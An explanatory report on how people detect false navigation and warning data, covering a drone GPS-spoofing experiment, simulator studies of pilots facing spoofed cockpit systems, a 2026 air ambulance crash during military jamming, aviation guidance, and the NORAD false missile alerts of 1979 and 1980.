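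In a simulated attack, a drone turned 30 to 60 degrees off its course, and an alert naming that drone appeared 10 to 20 seconds later. The participant then compared the video with the map and could steer the drone towards more distinctive ground before deciding. Participants had to either take control of the drone and send it home or dismiss the alert as false before the drone left the map or the session ended.

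Such sharp turns soon put the drone over different ground. If the map keeps showing the drone on its planned line at the same speed, then after it has flown a distance d at an angle θ to that line, the true and reported positions are

2d × sin(θ/2)

apart. After one kilometre, that is about 520 metres for a turn of 30 degrees and a full kilometre for 60 degrees. For the change of less than four degrees that led the yacht off Italy astray, it would be less than 70 metres. The simulator can also produce gradual attacks, but this experiment did not use them.

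### How often the participants were right

| What had happened | Judged spoofed | Judged not spoofed |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 78% | 22% |
| False alarm | 16% | 84% |

Across both rows, the participants judged about 81 per cent of the alerts correctly. Someone who believed every alert would have been right 53 per cent of the time, because 8 of each participant's 15 alerts were real. The difference shows how much people can contribute as an additional sensor, and the participants had no formal training in finding spoofed drones.

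The participant judged every alert correctly in 23 of the 72 sessions and scored above 80 per cent in another 24, which together make up 65 per cent of the sessions. Each session had only six or nine alerts, so a score above 80 per cent allowed at most one mistake.

Twelve of the 36 participants, or a third, lost at least one drone to an attack. The figure in the paper's abstract is "only 17%" of participants, which matches only if the 12 are divided by the 72 sessions.

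The heavier load did not significantly change how well people detected spoofing, though with 36 participants the experiment could have missed a small effect. It didn't significantly affect the junction counts either. But the average damage score from the danger areas more than tripled, from 9.6 to 31.4, while the number of drones only doubled. This was probably because participants had less time to improve the routes. An operator who handles alerts well may therefore be neglecting other tasks.

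Slower decisions were less often right. Time spent on alerts had a correlation of −0.375 with the share judged correctly, so differences in time account for about 14 per cent of the variation in accuracy (0.375² ≈ 0.14). Zhu and colleagues took this as a sign that early detection is better and suggested guiding operators towards faster decisions. But hard comparisons probably take longer and go wrong more often, in which case hurrying people would not help. To separate the two explanations, the team would have had to give some participants less time than others for the same alerts.

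People with more video game experience also did better. The two who played daily judged every alert correctly, but two people are too few to justify choosing drone operators by gaming experience.

### Roads, coastlines and buildings

The participants relied on three kinds of landmark. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues) gives figures for 641 attempts to check a drone's position.

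| What the participant compared | Share of attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Distinctive buildings | 17.0% | 19.3% |

The team guessed that people preferred roads because an unusual junction may be easier to see than a building and quicker to check than a coastline. The advantage in accuracy is less certain. These shares correspond to about 380 attempts that relied on roads and 260 on something else, and a gap of five percentage points between groups of that size could be due to chance. The participants also chose their own landmarks, so they may have used roads mostly where the comparison was easy.

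In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) looked for patterns in the order of participants' actions. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats recorded actions as signs of a few underlying stages and estimates how people move between them. They found two dominant strategies that did not differ significantly in how often they led to a correct answer, which gives instructors little reason to insist on one of them.

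### Choosing when to check

A slow attack may never trigger an alert, so someone has to decide when the operator should look at the video. *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) models this decision as a game against an attacker who knows the drone's true location.

1. The map is a grid. When the drone tries to fly north, the attacker can leave it alone or push it north-east or north-west.
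2. The planning software doesn't know which of these happened, so it keeps track of every square the drone could be in. There are three possible squares after one move north and nine after four.
3. At some point the operator checks the video. The chance of finding the true position depends on how different the true and reported places look.
4. The software searches for the route and the moment of checking that give the best chance of success against the worst the attacker can do, while keeping the drone out of danger areas.

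Checking too early wastes the operator's time because the drone is still close to its reported position, and its true position may look like the reported one. If the operator checks too late, the drone may already have strayed into danger. In one example on an eight-by-eight grid, where attacks could begin after the second move, the best time to check was the fourth move, and the software could keep the drone safe only until the sixth. The drone needed at least three checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching the target. With three, the chance ranged from 33.7 to 94.4 per cent, depending on what the attacker did.

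These results come from a model and depend on how well it predicts human mistakes. For the version in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar and colleagues showed people 100 pairs of aerial pictures and asked how similar the two pictures in each pair looked. They trained a program to predict the answers from the roads, terrain and buildings in each pair. With these predictions, the planner could choose a longer route over ground where a diverted drone's video would look clearly wrong. The model leaves out the operator's skill and workload, and assumes that repeating a check doesn't change the chance of success.

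The team tested the idea with still pictures. Participants saw the target and two places a diverted drone might reach, one from the shortest route and one from the route the planner considered safest. They picked the place they were less likely to confuse with the target. One group showed no clear preference, and its members said they had been too rushed to look at both. Another group had enough time and picked the place from the safer route more often. This supports the planner's choice of ground, but no participants were supervising drones during the test.

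### What a verdict is worth when attacks are rare

Just over half of the alerts in the experiment were real. A military detector might raise far more false alarms than that, especially a sensitive one used where the enemy seldom attacks, and the operator's verdict would then mean much less. The following calculation uses the study's figures, with 78 per cent of real attacks and 16 per cent of false alarms judged to be spoofing. If 53 per cent of alerts are real, the chance that a verdict of "spoofed" is right is

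(0.53 × 0.78) / (0.53 × 0.78 + 0.47 × 0.16) ≈ 85 per cent.

If only 1 per cent are real and the operator is just as accurate, it is

(0.01 × 0.78) / (0.01 × 0.78 + 0.99 × 0.16) ≈ 5 per cent.

| Share of alerts that are real | Chance that "spoofed" is right | Chance that "not spoofed" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 85% | 23% |
| 10% | 35% | 3% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.3% |

A verdict of "spoofed" multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.78 / 0.16, or about 5, so an attack that was very unlikely before the verdict is still unlikely after it. A second operator who was equally accurate and made independent mistakes would raise the probability of an attack from 5 per cent to only about 19 per cent, but two people looking at the same stretch of forest would tend to make the same mistakes.

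The check is still useful when attacks are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 alerts were real attacks, operators would recognise about 8 of them. They would also recall about 158 drones that were not under attack, compared with 990 if every alert led to a recall. Only about 5 per cent of the drones that operators recalled would have been under attack, so recalling one makes sense only if losing it would be roughly 20 times as bad as abandoning its mission. A less disruptive response, such as keeping the drone over a distinctive road junction for another look, makes sense even when an attack is much less likely.

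The calculation also assumes that people stay as careful after a hundred false alarms as they were after seven. They would probably become less careful and miss more real attacks.

### Conditions that made the task easier

The alert warned participants that something might be wrong and showed them which drone to examine. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out the problem of staying watchful through a long, uneventful shift. Without an alert, an operator would have to keep comparing several videos with the map. Pilots can face a similar problem when false signals reach their instruments without a warning. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), a study of student pilots, still calls the lack of research on how people respond to spoofing a significant gap.

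The experiment also assumed that the video was genuine and clear. GPS spoofing cannot alter the video, but an enemy who had broken into the drone's data link might replay an old recording that matched the false route. The video is also little help in darkness or cloud.

The study does not identify its participants as military operators, whose training may make them behave differently. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (2019), a study of people supervising an unmanned ground vehicle, notes that the armed forces normally train operators to trust their systems rather than suspect them. Gay's *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems* used related simulations with US Air Force personnel to examine how operators worked with an automatic attack detector called Sentinel. Sentinel's alerts alone did not make the operators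 suspicious, but they could prompt a wider search for information, which might then lead to suspicion. An alert is therefore of limited use if the operator has no other information to check.

### Why the map and the video both mattered

The participants did better than the alerts alone because the screen showed them a source of information that the simulated spoofer could not alter. With only the map, they could not have told which alerts were real, however careful they were.

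The operators also needed the map. If a fallback display had removed the GPS position as soon as an alert appeared, they would have had to work out where the drone was from video of a road junction alone, which is much harder than deciding whether the video matches a claimed location. This suggests that a console should keep the suspect position on the screen during the check, clearly marked as doubtful, next to the raw video. The experiment did not test this against any alternative, since every participant used the same display.

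The video must also stay free of the suspect data. Some consoles could use the drone's reported position to overlay street names or target labels on it. During a spoofing attack, those labels would match the map even though the ground in the video did not, so the operator should be able to switch them off.

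## Pilots faced with false instruments and false warnings

Airline crews on ordinary flights now face reported positions that may be false, as the volunteers in the drone experiment did in a simulator. Much of the interference comes from military transmitters near war zones and test ranges. The cockpit systems described here are conventional automation without AI, but like a military console, they turn many inputs into a map, a warning or an instruction. Aircraft have also always kept simpler instruments that a crew can fall back on.

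### Spoofing on ordinary flights

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, counted 36,253 cases of GPS interference from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* divides these into 25,756 reports of jamming, up 58 per cent, and 10,497 of spoofing, up 375 per cent. The Middle East and Europe had the most cases.

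The true number is probably much higher. The same article cites a separate workgroup's estimate that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing from mid-July to mid-August 2024. The two figures come from different datasets, but a gap that wide suggests that most affected crews never file a report. In June 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put the worldwide average at 900 spoofing reports a day, according to *GNSS Interference*, a page from the pilot-training company FlightSafety.

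### The crash near White Sands

Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance flew into the Capitan Mountains in New Mexico, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, describes the sequence of events.

| Local time | Event |
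|---|---|
| 23:52 | The aircraft, a twin-engined Beech C90, leaves Roswell to collect a patient in Ruidoso |
| 00:00 | A controller tells the crew they are 1,000 feet too high. The pilot reports the loss of GPS, asks for a heading and requests a GPS-based approach |
| 00:01 | The controller asks a supervisor to have the jamming stopped. The pilot soon requests a landing by ground-based radio beams instead |
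| About 00:05 | The supervisor contacts the military |
| 00:08 | The crew report that they can see Ruidoso, and the controller clears them to land by eye |
| About 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military that it can resume jamming |
| 00:15 | The aircraft hits a mountainside at about 9,950 feet |

The military had announced the jamming in advance, and the notice was in the crew's flight briefing. Three other aircraft reported losing GPS while the controller was guiding this one.

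The cause of the crash is still unknown. Investigators expect to finish their final report in 2027, according to WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026). John Cox, a retired airline pilot, said in the article that losing GPS should not lead to the loss of an aircraft, and asked why a crew who could see the runway would fly into a mountain. One possible answer is that there was no moon, so the crew may have seen the town's lights but not the dark ridge in front of the town.

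The fallbacks may also have been less reliable than they appeared. A pressure altimeter shows the right height only after the crew has set the local air pressure, and crews were not allowed to fly either of Ruidoso's instrument approaches without a local reading. The airport's automatic weather station was out of service. The NTSB does not say whether the crew had the reading from another source, or whether the aircraft carried a terrain warning system that could work without GPS.

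Todd Humphreys, whose team spoofed the helicopter drone at White Sands in 2012, thinks the jamming was a safety measure. Some tests at the range use false GPS signals, and he explained in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) that the Army surrounds these tests with jammers so that the false signals don't mislead civil aircraft. If he is right, the Army deliberately left passing pilots with no GPS position rather than a false one, which is usually better but still takes away the instrument they rely on most.

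The laboratory also claims on its page that the NTSB found jamming to be a factor in the accident, which goes further than the preliminary report. In November the Army was still declining to comment because of the investigation. Vincent (2026), in *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians*, reported that Lisa Dyer, the alliance's director, wanted the military to look for a larger test range.

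### Thirty airline pilots and three false inputs

*A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020), a study by researchers at Oxford University and a Swiss defence institute, tested how pilots respond when false input produces a warning or an instruction. The 30 pilots were qualified to fly the Airbus A320 or recently had been. Each flew a practice run in a simulator, then three flights of about half an hour, each with a different attack. They knew the study was about cyberattacks but not which systems would be attacked.

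| Attacked system | First response | Later response | Pilots who felt less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | 20 abandoned the landing, 10 landed | 12 switched the system off | 14 |
| Collision warning | 29 obeyed its instructions | 26 turned it down, 11 of them all the way to standby | 28 |
| Landing guidance | 26 abandoned the landing, 4 landed | 25 would not have trusted it again on that flight | 19 |

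The terrain warning system measures height by timing radar echoes from the ground, so an attacker near the runway can send false echoes that arrive slightly early. If the height appears to shrink by Δh, the echo time has to shrink by

Δt = 2Δh / c,

where c is the speed of light. To imitate ground approaching at 15 metres per second, enough to set off the alarm at 500 feet, the attacker has to shorten the echo by only about a ten-millionth of a second each second.

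The pull-up alarm sounded when pilots were roughly 500 feet above the ground. Two-thirds pulled up at once and described the decision as automatic. Most of those who landed anyway had recognised the alarm as false, helped by the good weather. On the second approach, 11 pilots switched the system off, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and one climbed away again, then switched the system off on the third approach.

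The collision warning system sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to work out whether any will come too close. It first announces "traffic". If the other aircraft keeps approaching, the system orders a climb or descent that the crew must begin within seconds. Smith and colleagues simulated an attacker who faked replies from nonexistent aircraft, up to ten times in one flight. Some pilots said they normally get at most one such order a year.

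The pilots who turned the system down first obeyed an average of 4.5 of its orders. Six pilots also changed course or height on their own initiative to avoid the false traffic, and two flew back to the airport they had come from. Of the four who left the system fully on, three suspected that the traffic was false but thought it too risky to turn the warnings down. The fourth didn't know that the simulator allowed pilots to turn them down.

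The attack on the landing guidance set off no alarm. A radio beam called the glideslope normally leads an aircraft down to the start of the runway at an angle of 3 degrees. The simulated attacker sent out a copy that ended 2.05 kilometres further along, which put the aircraft too high by

2,050 × tan 3° ≈ 107 metres.

Everything looked normal to the pilots until they came out of the cloud and saw the lights beside the runway, which change colour when an aircraft is too high. On average, they abandoned the approach at 930 feet, just over a minute before they would have touched down.

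The 26 pilots who went around then chose five different ways to land. Nine used GPS, eight followed the landing system's horizontal beam but ignored the vertical one, six landed by eye, two asked for a controller's radar guidance and one used a radio beacon. All five methods worked, but an attacker who was also spoofing GPS could have misled the nine pilots who relied on it.

### The price of switching off a warning

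*Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the study, states that pilots switched off the attacked safety system in 38 per cent of cases, but does not show the calculation. Two counts match that figure. Twelve pilots switched off the terrain warning and 11 the collision warning, which makes 23 out of 60 flights. Adding the 11 pilots who stopped using the landing system altogether because they could not identify the fault makes 34 out of 90. The version published in 2020 says instead that at least a third of the pilots switched the system off in each attack. Neither figure is the share of pilots who rejected all their safety systems.

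The pilots lost different amounts of protection:

- With the terrain warning off, that system would no longer alert the crew to rising ground. The land around the simulated airport was fairly flat and some pilots knew it, but the same decision in mountains would be far more dangerous.
- With the collision warning in its traffic-only setting, the crew still hears about nearby aircraft but gets no order to climb or descend.
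- On standby, the system stops looking for other aircraft and cannot agree with another aircraft's system on which of them should climb.

In 2011 a Delta airliner took off with its transponder, the radio that answers queries from radar and other aircraft, switched off. It came close to three other aircraft in the ten minutes before anyone noticed. A failed transponder contributed to a fatal collision over Brazil in 2006.

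The pilots were not simply careless, because a false order to climb can send an aircraft towards real traffic or injure people standing in the cabin. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rest of a flight has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision that only the warning system would prevent, and that each false order obeyed has a one-in-eight-million chance of causing an accident. Leaving the system on is then safer as long as fewer than eight more false orders arrive. But the attacker decides how many arrive, and the pilot knows none of these numbers.

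The traffic-only setting is a sensible compromise because it removes the dangerous orders but still gives some warning. Fifteen pilots ended their flight in that setting. Another 11 switched from it to standby, most of them after hearing several more announcements of traffic that wasn't there.

Smith and colleagues did not follow the false alarms with a real one, so the experiment cannot show how often pilots who had switched a system off would then have hit something. The pilots also flew alone, on gaming computers with general-purpose controls, while a researcher pressed buttons for them. Twenty-six of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by this. A second pilot could have taken over some of the work and might have argued for leaving the warnings on.

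### Student pilots and a false course

Pilots with less experience and no alarm to help them had more trouble working out what was wrong. For *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, researchers put 30 student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida into a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engined aircraft with two main screens. Each flew three scenarios:

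1. On a flight to Page Field in Fort Myers, false distances, times and courses led towards a larger airport nearby.
2. On an approach to Tampa in bad weather, the screen showed too high an airspeed and a course towards the wrong one of two parallel runways.
3. After take-off from Daytona Beach, the airspeed on the screen fell to zero.

The students took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond. Beginners averaged 52.3 seconds, students with a private licence 46.9, and those with a commercial licence or an instructor's rating 42.0. At 110 knots, an ordinary speed for a Cessna, the aircraft covers about 2.6 kilometres in 46.7 seconds.

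It is hard to tell how reliable that trend is. The researchers report a highly significant difference, but they give a test threshold of 7.71, which should be about 3.35 for three groups with 30 people in all. A separate test did link experience with fewer failures and fewer dangerous outcomes.

All the students seem to have assumed at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, and students at every level showed little awareness of spoofing. The more experienced students were more likely to radio for help when they were unsure, which is a good response even when nobody has identified the fault.

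In two of the scenarios, though, the students' mistake was reasonable. A real aircraft measures airspeed from air pressure, not from GPS, so a pilot whose airspeed reading drops to zero should suspect the airspeed instrument. The study counted some students who did so as misled. The first scenario is therefore the best evidence on GPS spoofing, because it falsified information that GPS actually supplies.

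Even that scenario was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the software could not falsify the map on the second screen. The map kept showing the aircraft's true position and track, so a student could find the error by comparing the two screens. Real spoofing would usually have moved the map as well. The test was harder in other respects, because the researchers had removed all alarms, backup navigation and air traffic controllers.

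The students spent about 71 per cent of their viewing time on the main flight display and the course and time readouts. Those who looked at these more tended to notice problems later, but the correlation was only 0.189, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation. The study also describes signs of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a first guess, in students of all levels. A single analyst identified these signs by observation, using an unvalidated yes-or-no measure, and the researchers treat the results as ideas for further work.

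### What a crew should do when it suspects spoofing

Current guidance from regulators and pilots' organisations amounts to roughly this procedure:

1. **Look for disagreement.** In March 2026 the FAA expanded its list of symptoms, which AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* (2026) summarises: a clock that shifts, positions that do not match, odd behaviour on the moving map and false terrain warnings.
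2. **Keep flying the aircraft.** EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from the European Union's aviation regulator, warns that comparing sources quickly adds to the workload and tempts crews to concentrate on the technical fault at the expense of everything else.
3. **Compare the position with sources that do not use satellites.** Military Aerospace's *What happens when an aircraft loses GPS?* lists inertial sensors, controllers and two kinds of ground station. One, called VOR, shows the aircraft's direction from the station, and the other, DME, its distance.
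4. **Take GPS out of the navigation computer,** if the equipment allows it. The FAA cautions that some crews may be unable to deselect the false signal, or even to identify it.
5. **Tell the controller, and land with ground-based aids.** In July 2026 EASA added standard phrases for these conversations. In areas with an announced military test, the FAA asks pilots not to report interference unless they need help, presumably to keep the radio free.

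The FAA's briefing also offers the principle "Trust Your Instruments", which is useful only to a crew that knows which instruments depend on GPS. The dependencies vary between aircraft, but a typical list looks like this:

| Instrument or function | Effect of false GPS | What the crew can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Moving map, GPS-based approaches | Wrong position or course | VOR, DME, the landing system's radio beams |
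| Forward-looking terrain warning | False alarms, or silence near real mountains | Charted safe heights, the radar altimeter |
| Position the aircraft broadcasts to others | Controllers and other crews see it in the wrong place | Controllers' own radar |
| Charts on a tablet | The aircraft symbol is in the wrong place | The same chart without the symbol |
| Clock and data links | Wrong time, lost messages | A watch, voice radio |
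| Inertial position | Gradual error, if GPS corrects it | VOR and DME |
| Pressure altimeter, airspeed indicator, magnetic compass | None | One another |

The terrain warning is the hardest of these to handle. According to the FAA's briefing, spoofing can make it sound repeatedly, and the crew cannot mute it, so they must either ignore it or carry out the full emergency climb. Ignoring it is risky at night in mountains. Many airliners have a switch that turns off only the forward-looking part of the system, which compares the GPS position with stored terrain. The older part, which uses the radar altimeter, stays on. GPS spoofing cannot affect that part, though the attack in the Oxford study could. A crew should use the switch only when they are sure of their position by other means.

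### False data that stays on board

AVweb notes the FAA's warning that the effects of spoofing can persist after an aircraft has left the affected area. The GPS receiver may have stored a false time or date and have trouble finding the real satellites again. Other equipment may have copied the false time or position and continue to use it.

Inertial navigation can carry the error furthest. Suppose that a false signal shifts the inertial system's position by 5 nautical miles and its estimate of the aircraft's speed by 2 knots before the crew deselects GPS. The speed error adds 2 miles every hour, so after three hours the position is off by

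5 + 3 × 2 = 11 nautical miles,

even though no false signal has reached the aircraft in that time. An inertial system that GPS had never corrected would have only its own, much slower drift.

The system's own safeguards can then make recovery harder. If spoofing has already corrupted the navigation filter's prediction, genuine GPS readings look wrong to the filter, and it may keep rejecting them. A crew that sees "GPS rejected" could then trust the corrupted prediction over the genuine GPS signal.

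For these reasons, the pilots' federation IFALPA recommends in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026) that airlines reset the aircraft on the ground after every flight with suspected interference, to erase the false data from all its systems. The FAA also wants crews to record the interference in the maintenance log. Otherwise, the next crew could take over an aircraft that already shows a wrong position at the gate.

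### What reverting requires

A crew can revert safely only if they know beforehand which functions the false signal has reached. Working this out in flight takes time and is easy to get wrong under pressure. The pilot near Ruidoso reported losing GPS and then requested a GPS-based approach, although he or she may have hoped the signal would return. Pilots in the Oxford study pointed out that they had no checklist for false collision warnings, which helps explain why they chose so many different responses.

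Pilots who suspect spoofing need instruments that do not depend on the false source. A second GPS receiver does not help when GPS is being spoofed, and neither does an inertial system that has been taking corrections from the first receiver for an hour. The airport's radio beams are a usable fallback if the attacker is spoofing GPS, but not if the attacker is imitating the beams. No single set of basic instruments is right for every attack, and IFALPA wants authorities to keep the older ground stations in service so that crews have a choice.

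Pilots also need practice, because their skills fade when they rely on GPS every day. One of the other pilots who lost GPS near Ruidoso had difficulty identifying a ground station and needed extra help from the controller. In the Oxford study, 28 of the 30 pilots thought simulator training for such attacks would be valuable, though they were answering the person who had run the experiment. Some warned that careless training could teach pilots to ignore genuine alarms. Spoofing itself can have the same effect. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* quotes the FAA's list of spoofing's effects on pilots, which includes mistrust of the aircraft's systems and slow or wrong responses to alerts.

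Help from the ground is limited too. Interference over a wide area forces every crew there to revert at about the same time, and all of them may ask the same controller for headings. Near Ruidoso, this involved four aircraft on a quiet night. The air ambulance's position broadcasts took about six minutes to return to normal after the controller asked for the jamming to stop, and less than three minutes later the supervisor told the military it could resume.

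## The false missile attack shown at NORAD in 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) showed a mass Soviet missile attack on the United States. Test data had accidentally reached a live military display, and neither an enemy nor AI was involved. Officers established that the attack was false by checking the sensors, much as an operator with a fallback display would. In June 1980, false missiles appeared on American screens again, this time because of a faulty component, and their number kept changing.

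### Two routes from the sensors

NORAD, a joint command of the United States and Canada, ran its warning computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the sensors that supplied data to these computers. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's burning motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile.

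Officers at four command posts judged what the data meant. Besides NORAD, these were the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve post in Maryland. By 1980 the satellites and the newest radars for spotting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts. NORAD analysed the same data and sent its results to the other three. An officer at SAC therefore had two separately computed displays of a possible submarine attack. The other radars reported only to NORAD.

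A Soviet missile launched from land would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine would have taken less. If a detection looked doubtful, the duty officers discussed it in a telephone conference. If it looked more serious, they held a "threat assessment conference" with senior commanders. The last step was a conference that included the president, which nobody had ever called. In 1979 the duty officers held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America, so they had practice in ruling out false detections.

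### How the test got out

NORAD was developing a new computer system, 427M, and testing its software on equipment connected to the live warning system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that a test scenario had been fed into the online computers by mistake.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records, software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as part of a test, and its output passed into the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. The collection calls newspaper reports that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. NORAD's staff had seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money.

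After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, General Hartinger (1980), reported to the head of the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

### The first minutes

The main official account is a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. It is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a covering note by Odom, a White House military aide. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false and began the procedure for an incoming mass raid. The officer in charge at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

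Because officers at SAC and the Pentagon had data directly from the sensors, they noticed discrepancies in less than a minute that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. Their display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected none and the satellites had registered no launches, although both kinds of sensor were working normally. Brown wrote that the conference ruled the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

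David Wright (2015) reports in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that NORAD's staff checked their screens by contacting the radar sites, which had detected no attack. Such checks were routine by the mid-1980s, when NORAD's command director immediately contacted sensor sites around the world after every reported launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

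Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Carter learned of the alarm only later. He wrote on Brown's memo that it was a serious mistake and "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a volume of official records.

Accounts differ on three points:

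- **The size of the attack.** Brown's figure of more than 200 covers submarine-launched missiles. A later posting by the National Security Archive gives 1,400 ballistic missiles, which may include the land-based ones.
- **The time it took.** The same posting states that after eight minutes NORAD concluded an "attack was underway", which does not fit Brown's six minutes. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) also gives six minutes, but its purpose was to reassure NATO allies and it probably drew on the Pentagon's version. Brown, too, had reason to present the system as sound.
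- **The nuclear forces.** Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft moved and that no nuclear unit raised its alert level. Wright says bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews to a higher alert, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes of a full alert. Both wrote decades later and may have mixed in the events of June 1980, when bomber crews certainly did start their engines.

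### Missile counts that did not match

At 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, since bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. The display then cleared, and after a pause it showed land-based missiles instead. A little later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched ones.

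Hart and Goldwater trace the false warning to a faulty 46-cent circuit in the equipment that composed NORAD's messages to the other posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to check that the lines were open. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The circuit changed zeros to 2s at random places in random posts' messages, so that 000 became 002 or 200. NORAD's staff had no screen showing what they were sending.

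Officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and the numbers differed significantly between posts.

The differences were evidence because a missile raid has only one size at any moment. Posts that receive copies of the same report should therefore show the same number, apart from small delays. A simplified calculation shows how much a mismatch can reveal. Suppose the fault makes each of three digits a 0 or a 2 with equal probability, separately for each post. Two posts then show the same number only 1 time in 8 and differ 87.5 per cent of the time. If delays would make them differ 5 per cent of the time in a real attack, a mismatch is

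0.875 / 0.05 = 17.5

times as likely under the fault. An officer who had thought an attack and a fault equally likely should now put the chance of an attack at 1 / (1 + 17.5), or about 5 per cent.

But matching numbers would not have proved an attack. In November, SAC and the Pentagon received the same false warning because the test data had entered NORAD's computers before the system copied the data for the other posts. Comparing the posts' numbers reveals only errors that arise after the data is copied.

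A mismatch also does not rule out a real attack, which could coincide with the fault. Hart and Goldwater found "an air of confusion" even after officers had recognised the data as false, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

Three days later, NORAD's engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. They reproduced it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. A White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reports that officers handled this alarm without a threat assessment conference, although GAO lists one. Brown later told Carter that the suspected circuit had not failed again in tests, so it was not completely certain that the circuit was the cause.

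A well-known story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, also more likely belongs to the June alarm. In the National Security Archive's version, taken from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later CIA director, an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. The Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, and so does the number 2,200, which contains only 2s and 0s, though 250 does not fit that pattern.

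### The path around the faulty computer

| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the false data entered | NORAD's warning computers | The equipment that composed NORAD's outgoing messages |
| NORAD's own screens | Mass attack | No missiles |
| Other posts' screens fed by NORAD | The same attack | Changing, conflicting numbers |
| Data straight from the sensors | No missiles | No missiles |

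On both occasions, officers could get the sensors' reports by a path that bypassed the faulty equipment. In November, even a simple second screen would have shown the same false attack if NORAD's computers had fed it. SAC's telephone call to NORAD helped in June because the fault did not affect NORAD's own display. In November, the same call would not have helped, at least until NORAD had checked with the sensors, because NORAD's staff were seeing the false attack too.

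Some radars reported only to NORAD, so SAC could not directly check what they had detected. The receiving post also had to process data that came straight from a sensor before anyone could read them, so a fault there could also have caused a false alarm.

The officers also had to know that the sensors were working, since a failed radar would have shown no missiles either.

### If the sensors themselves had been deceived

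A direct path delivers whatever the sensor reports, including a false detection. William Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that about a month before the November alarm, one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom was on the conference call, and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him as wondering how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

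Two days later, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that there was no evidence of a malfunction and that a falling Soviet space object looked less and less likely to be the cause. In 1981, GAO nevertheless attributed the warning to a rocket body close to re-entry. Because the equipment appeared to be in order, a call to the radar site would probably have confirmed the launch report, and only a different sensor could have contradicted it.

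The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test on 6 March 1980 and sent simulated data as real. In such a case, NORAD's display can match the station's data while both are false. Those involved recognised the mistake at once because everyone had known about the test for 72 hours, warning lights were on and a telephone conference was already open, but an enemy sending false data would not give notice.

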